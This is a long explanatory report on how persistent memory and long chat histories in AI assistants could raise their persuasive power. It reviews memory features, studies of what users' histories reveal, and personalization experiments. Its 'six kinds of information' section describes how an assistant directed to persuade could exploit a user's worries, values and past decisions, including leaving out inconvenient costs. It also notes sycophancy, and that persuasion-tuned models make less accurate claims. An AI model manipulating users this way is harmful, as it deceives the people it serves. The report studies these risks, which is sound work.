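# Persuasion risk from persistent memory and long conversation histories in AI assistants

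## How assistants remember users and how persuasion is measured

Persistent memory lets an AI assistant keep information about a user after a conversation ends and use it in later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok have some version of it. The companies built it so that people would not have to repeat themselves. But people also ask these assistants for advice, including on politics and what to buy, and researchers who study persuasion want to know how much more influence an assistant could have with a stored record of the user.

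Most persuasion experiments so far have given the model far less information than an assistant with persistent memory could hold. In an online study, for example, researchers might give the model a 41-year-old nurse's age, sex, party preference, and answer, 45 out of 100, to a question about whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The model then spends a few minutes arguing for an increase. If the same nurse had used an assistant every day for six months, its record could hold hundreds of conversations about her shifts, her debts, a quarrel with her brother over their mother's care, and the reasons she decided to move house. She would have shared all of this for her own purposes, not in response to a researcher's questions.

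The short profile and the six-month record reach the model by the same route. This section describes that route and then how researchers measure the effect.

### How stored text reaches a reply

A language model, the program underneath a chatbot, produces a reply from its weights and its input. The weights are billions of numbers set during training. The input is text made up of the user's latest message, the conversation so far, and the company's instructions, which the user normally does not see. Each new conversation starts with a fresh input, so a model without a memory feature cannot use anything from earlier conversations.

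A memory feature saves something from a conversation, either the words themselves or a summary of them. When the user later sends a message, software picks out the saved pieces that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input alongside the new message. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, described how simple the first version of ChatGPT's memory feature was in February 2024. Hidden instructions told the model that it could write a note to a tool named "bio", and that the note would appear in its input in future conversations.

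None of this requires changing the model's weights. Companies also train models on users' conversations, but that is a separate process with its own setting. Microsoft, for instance, lets Copilot users opt out of model training while keeping personalization.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes the company's newest memory system, includes an example of how much the added text can change a reply. A user asks what to buy to use automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the assistant gives a general checklist, and the user must work out which parts fit together. With memory, it starts from the user's own camera, housing and two flash units, and recommends one particular trigger.

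Assistants draw on several kinds of stored information, and most now combine them.

- **Saved memories** are short notes, such as "vegetarian" or "teaches kindergarten". The user can ask for one, or the assistant can write one unprompted. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, ChatGPT stores these notes apart from the conversations they came from.
- **Search over past chats** leaves the old conversations as they are and looks through them when a question calls for it. Claude does this with retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the input. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the search shows up in the conversation as a visible step.
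- **Generated user summaries** are descriptions of the user that software writes from many conversations and keeps revising. OpenAI gives the name "dreaming" to the background process that does this for ChatGPT. It picks up details that the user never asked to save, and it updates them, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July.
- **Connected data** comes from outside the assistant: email, photos, calendars, search and viewing history.

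An assistant connected to a user's data has to select which parts to give the model. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, the Google executive Srinivasan Venkatachary (2026) gives Gemini 3's input limit as one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and says that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses software to find and condense the pieces relevant to the request, a process it calls context packing. At any given moment the model has only a small part of what the company stores about the user, so how well the software selects matters as much as how much is stored.

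The selection is still fairly unreliable. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall on OpenAI's own test rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one, which still fails about one time in six. An assistant can also misinterpret facts that it recalls correctly. Josh Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warned that hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user goes there for a son who does.

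Users can see only some of what an assistant remembers and uses in its replies. ChatGPT may list sources under a reply, such as an old chat or an email, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. The memory summary that users can read and edit is also incomplete.

### Memory in five assistants, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing saved memories with a small share of ChatGPT users on February 13, 2024, and had extended the feature to free accounts by September 5. A larger change followed on April 10, 2025, when ChatGPT became able to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations as well as the saved notes, according to a later update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In June 2025, free users got a lighter version that drew only on recent chats. The newest system, which the technology news site Thurrott dates to June 4, 2026,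 relies on the generated summary. OpenAI released it first to paying users in the United States. The company had cut the computing power needed to serve free users about fivefold and planned to extend the system to them within weeks.

On February 13, 2025, Google began letting Gemini recall past chats for paying users (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). That August, Gemini began using past chats to shape its replies automatically. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* describes the setting as on by default, and 9to5Google (2025) reported that Europe would get it later than other markets. In late February 2026, past-chat memory began to reach free users worldwide, with Europe again due to get it later (9to5Google, 2026).

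In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence for paying subscribers in the United States. The feature connects Gemini to users' data in Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026) reported in April that Google had since opened it to free accounts in the United States and was extending it to most of the world outside Europe.

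Claude has been able to look back at earlier conversations since the summer of 2025, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. At first it did so only on request. TechRadar's *You can now give Claude access to memories of previous conversations* contrasted this with ChatGPT, which used past chats unless the user opted out. Anthropic then moved toward the same approach. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* introduced memory for business customers, and it reached all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to a Syracuse University guide for its staff and students. The early version rewrote a summary of the user every 24 hours. The current one files information by topic during the conversation, so a deadline changed in one chat is already correct in the next.

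Copilot had a memory feature by mid-May 2025, when Microsoft (2025) said Copilot would note a user's interactions and create "a richer user profile". xAI added memory to Grok in April 2025, in a beta that excluded users in the European Union and the United Kingdom, according to Dataconomy (2025).

The table gives the settings for personal accounts in 2026, except for Grok, where it gives those at launch.

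| Assistant | Default | Main controls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Uses past chats unless the user opts out | Switches for memory and chat history; editable summary; temporary chats | OpenAI, TechRadar |
| Gemini | Past chats on; Gmail, Photos and other apps off until the user connects them | Switch for past chats; choice of apps; temporary chats | Google, Woodward |
| Claude | Memory on; sensitive topics off | Pause, reset or edit by topic; single chats without memory; incognito chats | Anthropic |
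| Copilot | On in countries where Microsoft offers it | Switch for personalization; deletion of some or all memories | Microsoft |
| Grok (April 2025) | Beta, outside the EU and UK | Switch in Data Controls; deletion of single memories | Dataconomy |

These controls do less than a user might expect. Deleting a conversation in ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily delete the memories that came from it. In Gemini, a user can turn off personalization for a single chat, but Google says that chat may still affect replies in other chats. Copilot has a separate setting for data from other Microsoft products, including Bing, MSN and the Edge browser.

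Some assistants handle political views differently from other personal information, which matters because many persuasion experiments are about politics. By default, Claude does not store a user's politics in memory, and Microsoft designed Copilot not to personalize on political affiliation. A six-month record in either product may therefore lack the user's politics, which researchers' short profiles nearly always include. Anthropic applies its rule to stored memory but lists no matching exception for search over past chats, so an old political conversation could presumably still come up in a search. OpenAI warns on ChatGPT's help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

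### Persuasion effect, personalization gain and persuasive leverage

Researchers usually measure persuasion with a randomized experiment. They assign participants to groups at random, so that the groups start with similar views on average, and afterwards ask everyone how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. One point on that scale is called a percentage point (pp).

The **persuasion effect** is the average change in belief or behavior toward a chosen position, compared with a control group. The **personalization gain** is a model's persuasion effect when it has information about the user minus its effect when it doesn't.

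This example uses the nurse's study with invented numbers. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated, and afterward their average agreement that the government should raise the minimum wage is 50. A second group hears the case for a raise from a model that has no information about them, and their average is 58. A third group hears it from the same model, which now has a short profile of each person, and their average is 58.5.

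- Persuasion effect of the generic AI: 58 − 50 = 8 pp
- Persuasion effect of the personalized AI: 58.5 − 50 = 8.5 pp
- Personalization gain: 8.5 − 8 = 0.5 pp

Nearly all of the 8.5 pp shift in opinion came from the model's arguments, and adding the profile increased the effect by only about 6%. A newspaper could still truthfully report that personalized AI shifted opinion by 8.5 pp. Researchers need the group with the generic model to separate the two effects, because comparing only the personalized and control groups would give them just the total.

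The subtraction works only if the two models differ only in their information about the user. If the personalized group also got a newer model or longer conversations, the gain would include those effects too. The average also doesn't show how the gain is distributed across people. A gain of 0.5 pp could mean that everyone moved half a point further, or that one person in twenty moved ten points further and the rest did not respond to the profile. The second case would be more worrying if the same people responded on every issue.

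**Persuasive leverage** is the extra persuasive effect an assistant could produce by using its stored record of the user, whether or not it does so. This makes it harder to measure than a realized gain. Suppose the researchers add a fourth group, in which the model draws on six months of each participant's conversations, and this group ends at 61. The gain over the generic model is now 3 pp. Sampling error aside, the leverage is at least that large, since a better way of using the same record might achieve more. If the assistant these participants use at home never tries to persuade them, its realized gain is zero, but the leverage remains available to anyone who later decides to use it.

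Leverage could still be large when a short profile produces only a small gain, because four or five facts may have given the model little useful information. A long record may also provide little leverage, since much of what people tell an assistant may have no bearing on the issue in question, and the software may fail to retrieve the part that does.

### Knowledge, exposure and direction

Discussions of memory and persuasion often conflate three separate questions: what the assistant knows about the user, how long the user has dealt with it, and whether anyone directs it to persuade. The answers already vary independently across existing products.

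Users can now move their data from one company's assistant to another's. Google's *Make the switch* explains how to import memories and a full chat history from other assistants into Gemini, and Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing memories. Someone who switches to Gemini this way can give it years of personal detail to draw on before their first conversation with it.

The opposite case is a person who talks to Claude every day in incognito chats, which leave nothing in its memory. After a year, this person may trust Claude and rely on it for decisions. Any resulting influence would come from **repeated exposure**, meaning many interactions with the same assistant, which can change trust and reliance even if the assistant remembers nothing, so clearing stored memories would not reduce it.

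In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers tell the model which position to argue for. Everyday use usually involves no such instruction, although the model's developer, or a business that builds on the model, could add one to the hidden text in the input. An assistant can also shift opinions without such an instruction, for example through **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

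Using conversation history to target ads is a borderline case of persuasion by an assistant. If a user's settings allow both personalized ads and personalization in Copilot, Microsoft uses the Copilot conversation history to help choose which ads to show. The history then serves an advertiser's aims, but Copilot itself need not argue for the product.

The nurse's own assistant differs from the study's model in all of these conditions at once, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of its record. Suppose her assistant, with no instruction to persuade, moved her by 4 points and the study's model moved her by 8. The record might still have added a good deal if the lack of an instruction lowered the total, or it might have added nothing if the 4 points came from six months of growing trust.

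## What months of conversation reveal about a user

A long record can give an assistant extra influence only if it contains something useful for persuasion that a short profile lacks. Conversation histories are private, so researchers have to ask users for copies to check this. ChatGPT lets users export their history, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to the data companies hold about them. Several research groups have paid volunteers to get their histories in one of these ways and share them.

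Users' conversation histories can be long. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, reports 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, or about 160 each. But a long history isn't necessarily useful to a persuader, since many of the conversations may be about impersonal tasks such as spreadsheets.

### The Algorithmic Self-Portrait

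*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what ChatGPT had saved about real users. It uses part of a dataset described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026). For that dataset, 300 users requested their data under the GDPR, uploaded it to a website the researchers had built, and filled in a survey. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

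Dash and colleagues analyzed 80 of these users. They searched the files for every use of "bio", the tool ChatGPT uses to save memories, and traced each entry to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations, all belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

The study's four main figures are percentages of these entries, or look like it:

- **96% created by the system.** The researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", and found a request behind only 84 entries. ChatGPT wrote the rest unprompted, although a request in unusual wording would have escaped the search.
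- **28% with personal data** as the GDPR defines it, most often names and details of a person's economic, social or cultural identity. About 7% held data that the GDPR specially protects, mainly on health.
- **52% with psychological information**, meaning a statement about what the user wants, feels, intends, believes or knows. One example recorded a fear of failure in big career decisions.
- **84% grounded in what users said.**

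The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the entries for the second and third figures and checked samples by hand. The model's labels matched the human annotators' labels 93% of the time for psychological information but only 74% for personal data, so the 28% figure is a rough estimate.

The entries may contain less insight than the 52% figure suggests. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals of every kind. Beliefs, which would matter more to someone arguing about politics, appeared in 11% of them, or about 117 entries. That is fewer than two for each person who had any memories. The belief category is also broad. The researchers' example is that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

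On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's conversation or in ChatGPT's earlier memories about that user. Mint reported in October 2026 that about 84% of entries could be traced directly to something users had said, and the study's abstract describes the result in much the same way, but the figure measures shared words, not the share of traceable entries. When the researchers compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63%. Some of that difference would arise with any longer text, because it contains more words to match.

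In a second check, which better measures accuracy, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate how well each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the 9% with weak or no support may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

The participants were paid volunteers, nearly three-quarters of them men and almost all from the United States and Europe. People willing to share their chat history may also have less to hide in it than other users. The study covers only saved memories, not the past chats and generated summaries that ChatGPT now also uses, so the four percentages describe an older and narrower kind of record.

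Dash and colleagues also taught smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writing and ran them on users' other messages. The share of entries with psychological information rose only slightly, to between 55% and 59%, but the models produced many entries with no close match among ChatGPT's own. The saved memories therefore seem to have left out material that an assistant able to search whole conversations can access.

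### What models can infer from a history

An assistant can also draw conclusions that the user never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She mentions her illness in the message, but the assistant could also infer that she feels under pressure to keep working while sick, and that may be wrong.

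*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) measured stated and inferred information in the histories of ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An AI model classified 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. For a typical user, 52% of these messages came in the first half of their history, so people kept disclosing personal information at nearly the same rate for as long as they used ChatGPT.

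The researchers then removed the messages in which users described themselves outright, and asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model released in 2024, to guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how often a label is correct with the share of the group's members the model finds. The table compares the model with a strategy of always naming the largest group. The last column gives the median share of a history that the model needed before its answer was right and stayed right.

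| Attribute | Model's F1 | F1 from always naming the largest group | History needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 | 5% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | 5% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 | 70% |

These scores show a loss of privacy, but they add little evidence that long chat histories make an assistant more persuasive. Asking participants their age and gender gives more accurate answers than the model got from months of messages. The model misclassified half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age group. Voting preference was even harder to infer, with an F1 of 0.52 for 212 Indian users. That was higher than the 0.46 the model reached from the same people's Google searches, but a single survey question would have done better.

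Personality is more promising for a persuader, because few short profiles include it and people rarely state it. Psychologists often describe it with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a small language model to sort people into three groups on each trait. Random guessing among three equal groups would be right 33% of the time. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, the Euronews reporter Anna Desmarais (2026) writes that the best accuracy was 61%, that longer histories gave better results, and that the model did poorly on conscientiousness.

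Accuracy also varied with the subject of the conversation. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44% better than the baseline in relative terms, so a baseline of 33% would mean an accuracy of about 48%.

Other studies compare a model's estimates with users' questionnaire scores and report a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports an average correlation of 0.44 for GPT-4 when the chatbot had instructions to draw out personal information. The average fell to 0.22 in more natural conversation and was lower still when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary assistant. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people's scores, and 0.22 for about a twentieth.

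*Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found that GPT-4o's estimates of personality from 102 interviews barely correlated with the interviewees' own scores, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.18. The sample was 94% male. The same researchers then tested three other models on 555 interviews in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) and again stressed how limited the inferences were. The weak results may be partly due to the ten-question personality test they used, since two questions per trait give a noisy score. Current models are also much stronger than the ones in these studies and may do better. Still, months of ordinary requests for help seem to reveal less about personality than a short conversation designed to bring it out.

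More text doesn't always help, either. *ProfiLLM* (David, Meidan and colleagues, 2025) estimated users' technical skill from their questions to a support chatbot. A single question removed 55–65% of the error, and later ones removed little more. The users were simulated, so this is weak evidence about people, but it fits how quickly Llama's estimates of gender and country settled. For some traits, six months of conversation may reveal almost nothing more than the first week did.

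*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a profile drawn from someone's history captures their tastes. 348 people uploaded at least four weeks of ChatGPT conversations, and GPT-5.2 turned each person's messages into a 20-line summary. Participants then picked movies, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and a model given their summary picked on their behalf. People who chose unusual or varied titles were generally no more likely to get unusual or varied picks from their model. Models that saw a person's actual choices, such as their movie picks, matched these differences better. The study did not test persuasion, but its results suggest that a general summary can lose much of what distinguishes a person from others.

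### How users judge inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users the inferences that a model had drawn from their conversation histories. Each participant rated about twelve. Participants picked half of these themselves, and the other half were the most sensitive of the remainder, so the 215 inferences are not a random sample.

Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, 7% as neither accurate nor inaccurate, and about 16% as inaccurate. These ratings are a weaker test than a comparison with a questionnaire, because people readily agree with vague descriptions of themselves. But some of the inferences were specific, and a few covered things that participants hadn't noticed. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal. Another said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she saw an inference that she might be socially isolated.

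Participants' comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 found at least one uncomfortable. Comfort depended heavily on who would use the information. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. The researchers did not ask about political persuasion.

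### Six kinds of information and their possible uses

Suppose someone wanted to use the nurse's own assistant, which has a six-month record of its conversations with her, to persuade her that the government should raise the minimum wage. The record could help in ways her short profile could not.

**Fixed traits** would help least, because the short profile already includes her age, sex and occupation. The record might also allow a guess at her personality, with the modest accuracy described above.

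**Values** could determine how the assistant frames its case. In March the nurse asked for help with a complaint about a ward where the same few people always got the worst shifts, and she kept coming back to fairness. The assistant could present a higher minimum wage as fairness to people who do hard jobs. It would probably have to infer her values from the complaint, because people seldom discuss politics directly. Zaman and Garimella found political views in only 1.5% of the messages that contained personal information, or about one in 190 messages overall.

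**Current worries** could help the assistant choose which consequences to stress and when to bring them up. The nurse has two credit cards she can't pay off, and she worries about the cost of a carer for her mother. An honest adviser would tell her that a higher minimum wage might raise both the carer's pay and her own bill for the care. An assistant directed to persuade her could mention only the carer's pay. Worries are fairly common in real histories: mental state and mood made up 12% of the messages with personal information, and money another 6%. Short profiles almost never include such worries.

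**Relationships** could show whose opinions the nurse values. She has quarreled with her brother about their mother's care, so an argument that sounds like his might fail, while one that sounds like her closest colleague's might persuade her. Family life and relationships accounted for 4% of the messages with personal information.

**Past decisions** would let the assistant appeal to consistency. The nurse moved to a smaller house to be near her mother, so it could tell her that she has already put care for others ahead of money. Past decisions also show what someone did when they had to give something up, which a stated opinion doesn't. Consistent with this, Matz and colleagues got better results from people's actual choices, though only for movies, books and podcasts.

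**Reasons the person has found convincing** may be the most useful. When the nurse was deciding whether to move, she ignored the assistant's table of average costs and made up her mind after a colleague told her about a similar move. The conversation contains the arguments, her replies and what she did next, so it shows which kinds of argument persuade her as well as what she believes. An assistant could use this to argue for a higher minimum wage by opening with one hospital cleaner's story and leaving out the statistics.

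It is not known how often real histories contain this last kind of information. Zaman and Garimella sorted messages into twenty categories and Dash and colleagues used seven kinds of mental state, but neither scheme has a category for arguments that changed the user's mind. Such a record would also need careful reading, because people often explain a decision with reasons they thought of afterwards. The nurse, for example, may have wanted to move all along.

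### Errors and gaps in the record

Saved facts can go out of date. By summer the nurse has paid off one of her cards, but a memory from January may still describe her as in debt. Worries and feelings are the most likely to go out of date, which is a problem for a persuader because they are also among the main things that a short profile lacks. Dash and colleagues found that 14% of the psychological entries they identified recorded an emotion, such as feeling lonely at times. OpenAI's newer memory system revises old details, but only if the user mentions the change or the date makes it obvious.

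People also ask questions on behalf of others. When the nurse asks about the side effects of a heart drug, she may be asking for her mother or a patient, but the assistant could record that she has a heart condition herself. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, one participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the model treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another participant found someone else's name attached to them.

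Shared accounts cause similar confusion. If the nurse's teenage son does his homework on her account, his interest in the French Revolution and his opinions of his teachers may be recorded as hers. The donation studies can't show how common this is, because they matched each history to one person's survey answers, and a second user would only have made that person look harder to predict.

Assistants can store guesses as if they were facts. One user in the study by Dash and colleagues asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana," a reasonable guess that wasn't labeled as one. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, the model turned a participant's single request into a lasting habit. She wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." Errors like these could also spread if, as Dash and colleagues suspect, ChatGPT's earlier memories influence the ones it writes later.

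Some accurate records contain little that a persuader could use. If the nurse used her assistant only for rotas and discharge letters, six months of conversation might reveal her job, her hours and her writing style, but almost nothing about her politics or her family. Work and education was the largest category of personal information in Zaman and Garimella's data, at 25%. In *AI and My Values* (2026), only eight of 20 participants said they would know a stranger well after reading all of that person's private messages to friends and family, a much more intimate record.

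The studies underrepresent people with short conversation histories. Dash and colleagues required at least 100 conversations, and Zaman and Garimella excluded anyone with ten messages or fewer when they tested what a model could infer. An experiment that recruited ordinary users of an assistant would include many people about whom the assistant had much less information.

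## What short profiles add to persuasion in experiments

Several experiments have measured the personalization gain from a short profile, usually taken from a survey participants had filled in minutes earlier. The results appear to conflict, in large part because the studies measured different things and compared different groups. The largest study, on politics, found a personalization gain of less than half a percentage point. An experiment with advertisements found that people would pay $117 more for a weekend in Rome, and a debate experiment became known for an increase of 81.7%.

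### Political conversations with 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) produced the most precise estimate in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in their own words. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and afterwards everyone rated the statement again.

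The researchers decided at random whether a conversation would be personalized, and they tested three methods:

- Prompting. They added the participant's first rating and written reasons to the model's instructions.
- Further training. They trained models on about 9,000 conversations that had been especially persuasive. About half of the training conversations came with the participant's rating and reasons plus nine other items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion, and how important the issue was to them.
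- Choosing among replies. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn it picked the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies, either with or without the same eleven pieces of information.

This prompt contained more than demographics. If the nurse had taken part, it could have included her score of 45 on the minimum wage and her fear that a rise would make her mother's carer too expensive. Because the models had the participants' own reasons, the common explanation for small personalization gains, that age and party are poor guides to what someone thinks, can't fully explain the result here.

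Across all methods and experiments, personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.64), so the gain is almost certainly real. No method gained more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain would make little difference to a campaign, because it was only about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved opinions.

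Most of the other changes that the researchers tried had larger effects.

| Change | Extra persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods | +0.43 pp |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.63 pp |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimated trend) | +1.59 pp |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | +2.29 pp |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 pp |
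| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with the August 2024 version | +3.50 pp |

The instruction to use facts and evidence raised the persuasion effect from 8.34 to 10.60 percentage points, a 27% increase. The reward model raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 to about 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In both cases, the models also made more factual claims per conversation, but a smaller share of them were accurate.

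Two other instructions required the model to adapt to the listener, one by connecting its case to the person's core moral values and the other by drawing out their views before arguing. Both did worse than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. However, the profiles contained no measure of moral values, so the model had to guess them from whatever else it knew.

Two features of the design may have kept the personalization gain small. The reward model added only 0.63 pp to the commercial models, so giving it information about the participant probably could not have helped much. The models without this information could also learn some of it during the conversation, since an average of seven turns gives people time to explain why they disagree. The 0.43 pp gain therefore measures the benefit of having a few facts before the conversation starts rather than having to learn them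 during it.

One month later, the researchers asked participants from the first experiment for their opinions again. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. An opinion that had moved by 10 points would still be about 4 points from where it started. These figures describe the whole persuasion effect, not the personalization gain. If that gain faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 pp of it would remain after a month.

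### The 81.7% figure

The best-known estimate for personalized AI comes from a 2024 working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* reported that people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human, when GPT-4 had access to their personal information. The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), has 900 participants instead of 820 and reports an increase of 81.2%.

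Participants in the United States first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as "students should wear school uniforms". The researchers randomly assigned them a side to argue and matched them with another participant or GPT-4 for a debate of about ten minutes. Half of the opponents could see the six survey answers, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use them to build more convincing arguments. After the debate, participants rated their agreement again.

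An 81.2% increase in the odds of success is a smaller percentage increase in the chance of success. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a human opponent has a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1. Odds 81.2% higher are about 1.8 to 1, or a chance of about 64%.

The bigger problem is that the 81.2% increase comes from comparing GPT-4, which had the survey answers, to a human who didn't. Some of the increase could come from GPT-4 being a better debater than the average participant. The personalization gain is in the third row of the table.

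| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the survey answers, compared with a human without them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without the answers, compared with a human without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with the answers, compared with GPT-4 without them | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |
| Human with the answers, compared with a human without them | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

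In the May 2025 version, the difference between GPT-4 with and without the answers was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but the P value had been miscalculated. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected it to 0.07 in *Author Correction* and withdrew the claim that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperforms the ordinary version. They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage from personalization.

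The corrected result is weak evidence in either direction. The best estimate is still a sizable gain, but with only 150 debates per condition, the interval runs from a slight decrease in the odds to more than doubling them. It is also unclear what GPT-4 did differently when it had the survey answers. Salvi and colleagues compared the debate texts on features such as analytical language, emotional tone and reading ease, and found hardly any difference between the personalized and ordinary versions. The model wrote only one or two sentences per stage, which left little room for the long lists of facts that worked well in the British experiments. A well-chosen angle might matter more when arguments have to be that short.

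### Political messages and advertisements

Other experiments tested a single piece of text instead of a conversation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for 8,587 people in the United States. For the targeted group, the researchers gave the model one, three, five, seven or nine facts about each reader, picked at random from a list of ten: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. They told the model to use the facts without mentioning them, so that readers would not notice the targeting. A second group read a generic message, and a third read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong facts.

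Averaged over four political issues, the results were:

- Generic message: 6.20 pp
- Message tailored to the right facts: 4.83 pp
- Message tailored to the wrong facts: 3.12 pp

The personalization gain was therefore −1.37 pp, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. The gain varied by issue. The targeted messages did clearly worse than the generic one on sanctions against China (7.29 against 11.94 pp) and slightly better on digital privacy, though not significantly.

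Giving the model more facts made little difference. Each additional fact was associated with an increase of 0.13 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is the closest any of these studies came to testing whether a longer profile increases persuasion. It suggests that a ninth demographic fact adds very little persuasive effect beyond the first eight, but it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of information, such as worries or past decisions.

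The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype. A model that treats all Democrats as holding the typical Democratic view will misjudge many of them, and readers may find the resulting messages off-putting. Two other researchers objected that the study did not show personalization to be ineffective. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said they expected other experiments to find gains. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) later found that customized messages on controversial issues in the United States were also not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

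Experiments that matched a message to the reader's personality have had more positive results. In Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky's *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), ChatGPT rephrased political ads to suit different personalities, and people rated the ads that fitted their own as somewhat more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 participants in total. The researchers usually told the model just one thing about the reader, as in "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Twenty of the 33 effects they tested were statistically significant, including extraverts' preference for the ad written for extraverts.

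Most of these tests compared ads written for different psychological traits with each other, so they don't show that a tailored ad works better than a generic one. The political messages tailored to the wrong facts moved people only half as much as the generic message did, so a well-matched ad could beat a mismatched one and still be no better than a generic one. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their last study addresses it.

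For that study, the researchers invited back 297 people who had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier. They gave ChatGPT each person's most pronounced trait and had it write one ad for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. Someone low in conscientiousness might read that in Rome they could sleep in and forget about schedules. The researchers compared these ads with ones from a prompt that mentioned no trait. On a scale that went up to $2,000, people who saw the personalized Rome ad first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw the generic one first. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both ads, the difference was $58. For the sneakers, the difference was only a few dollars and not statistically significant.

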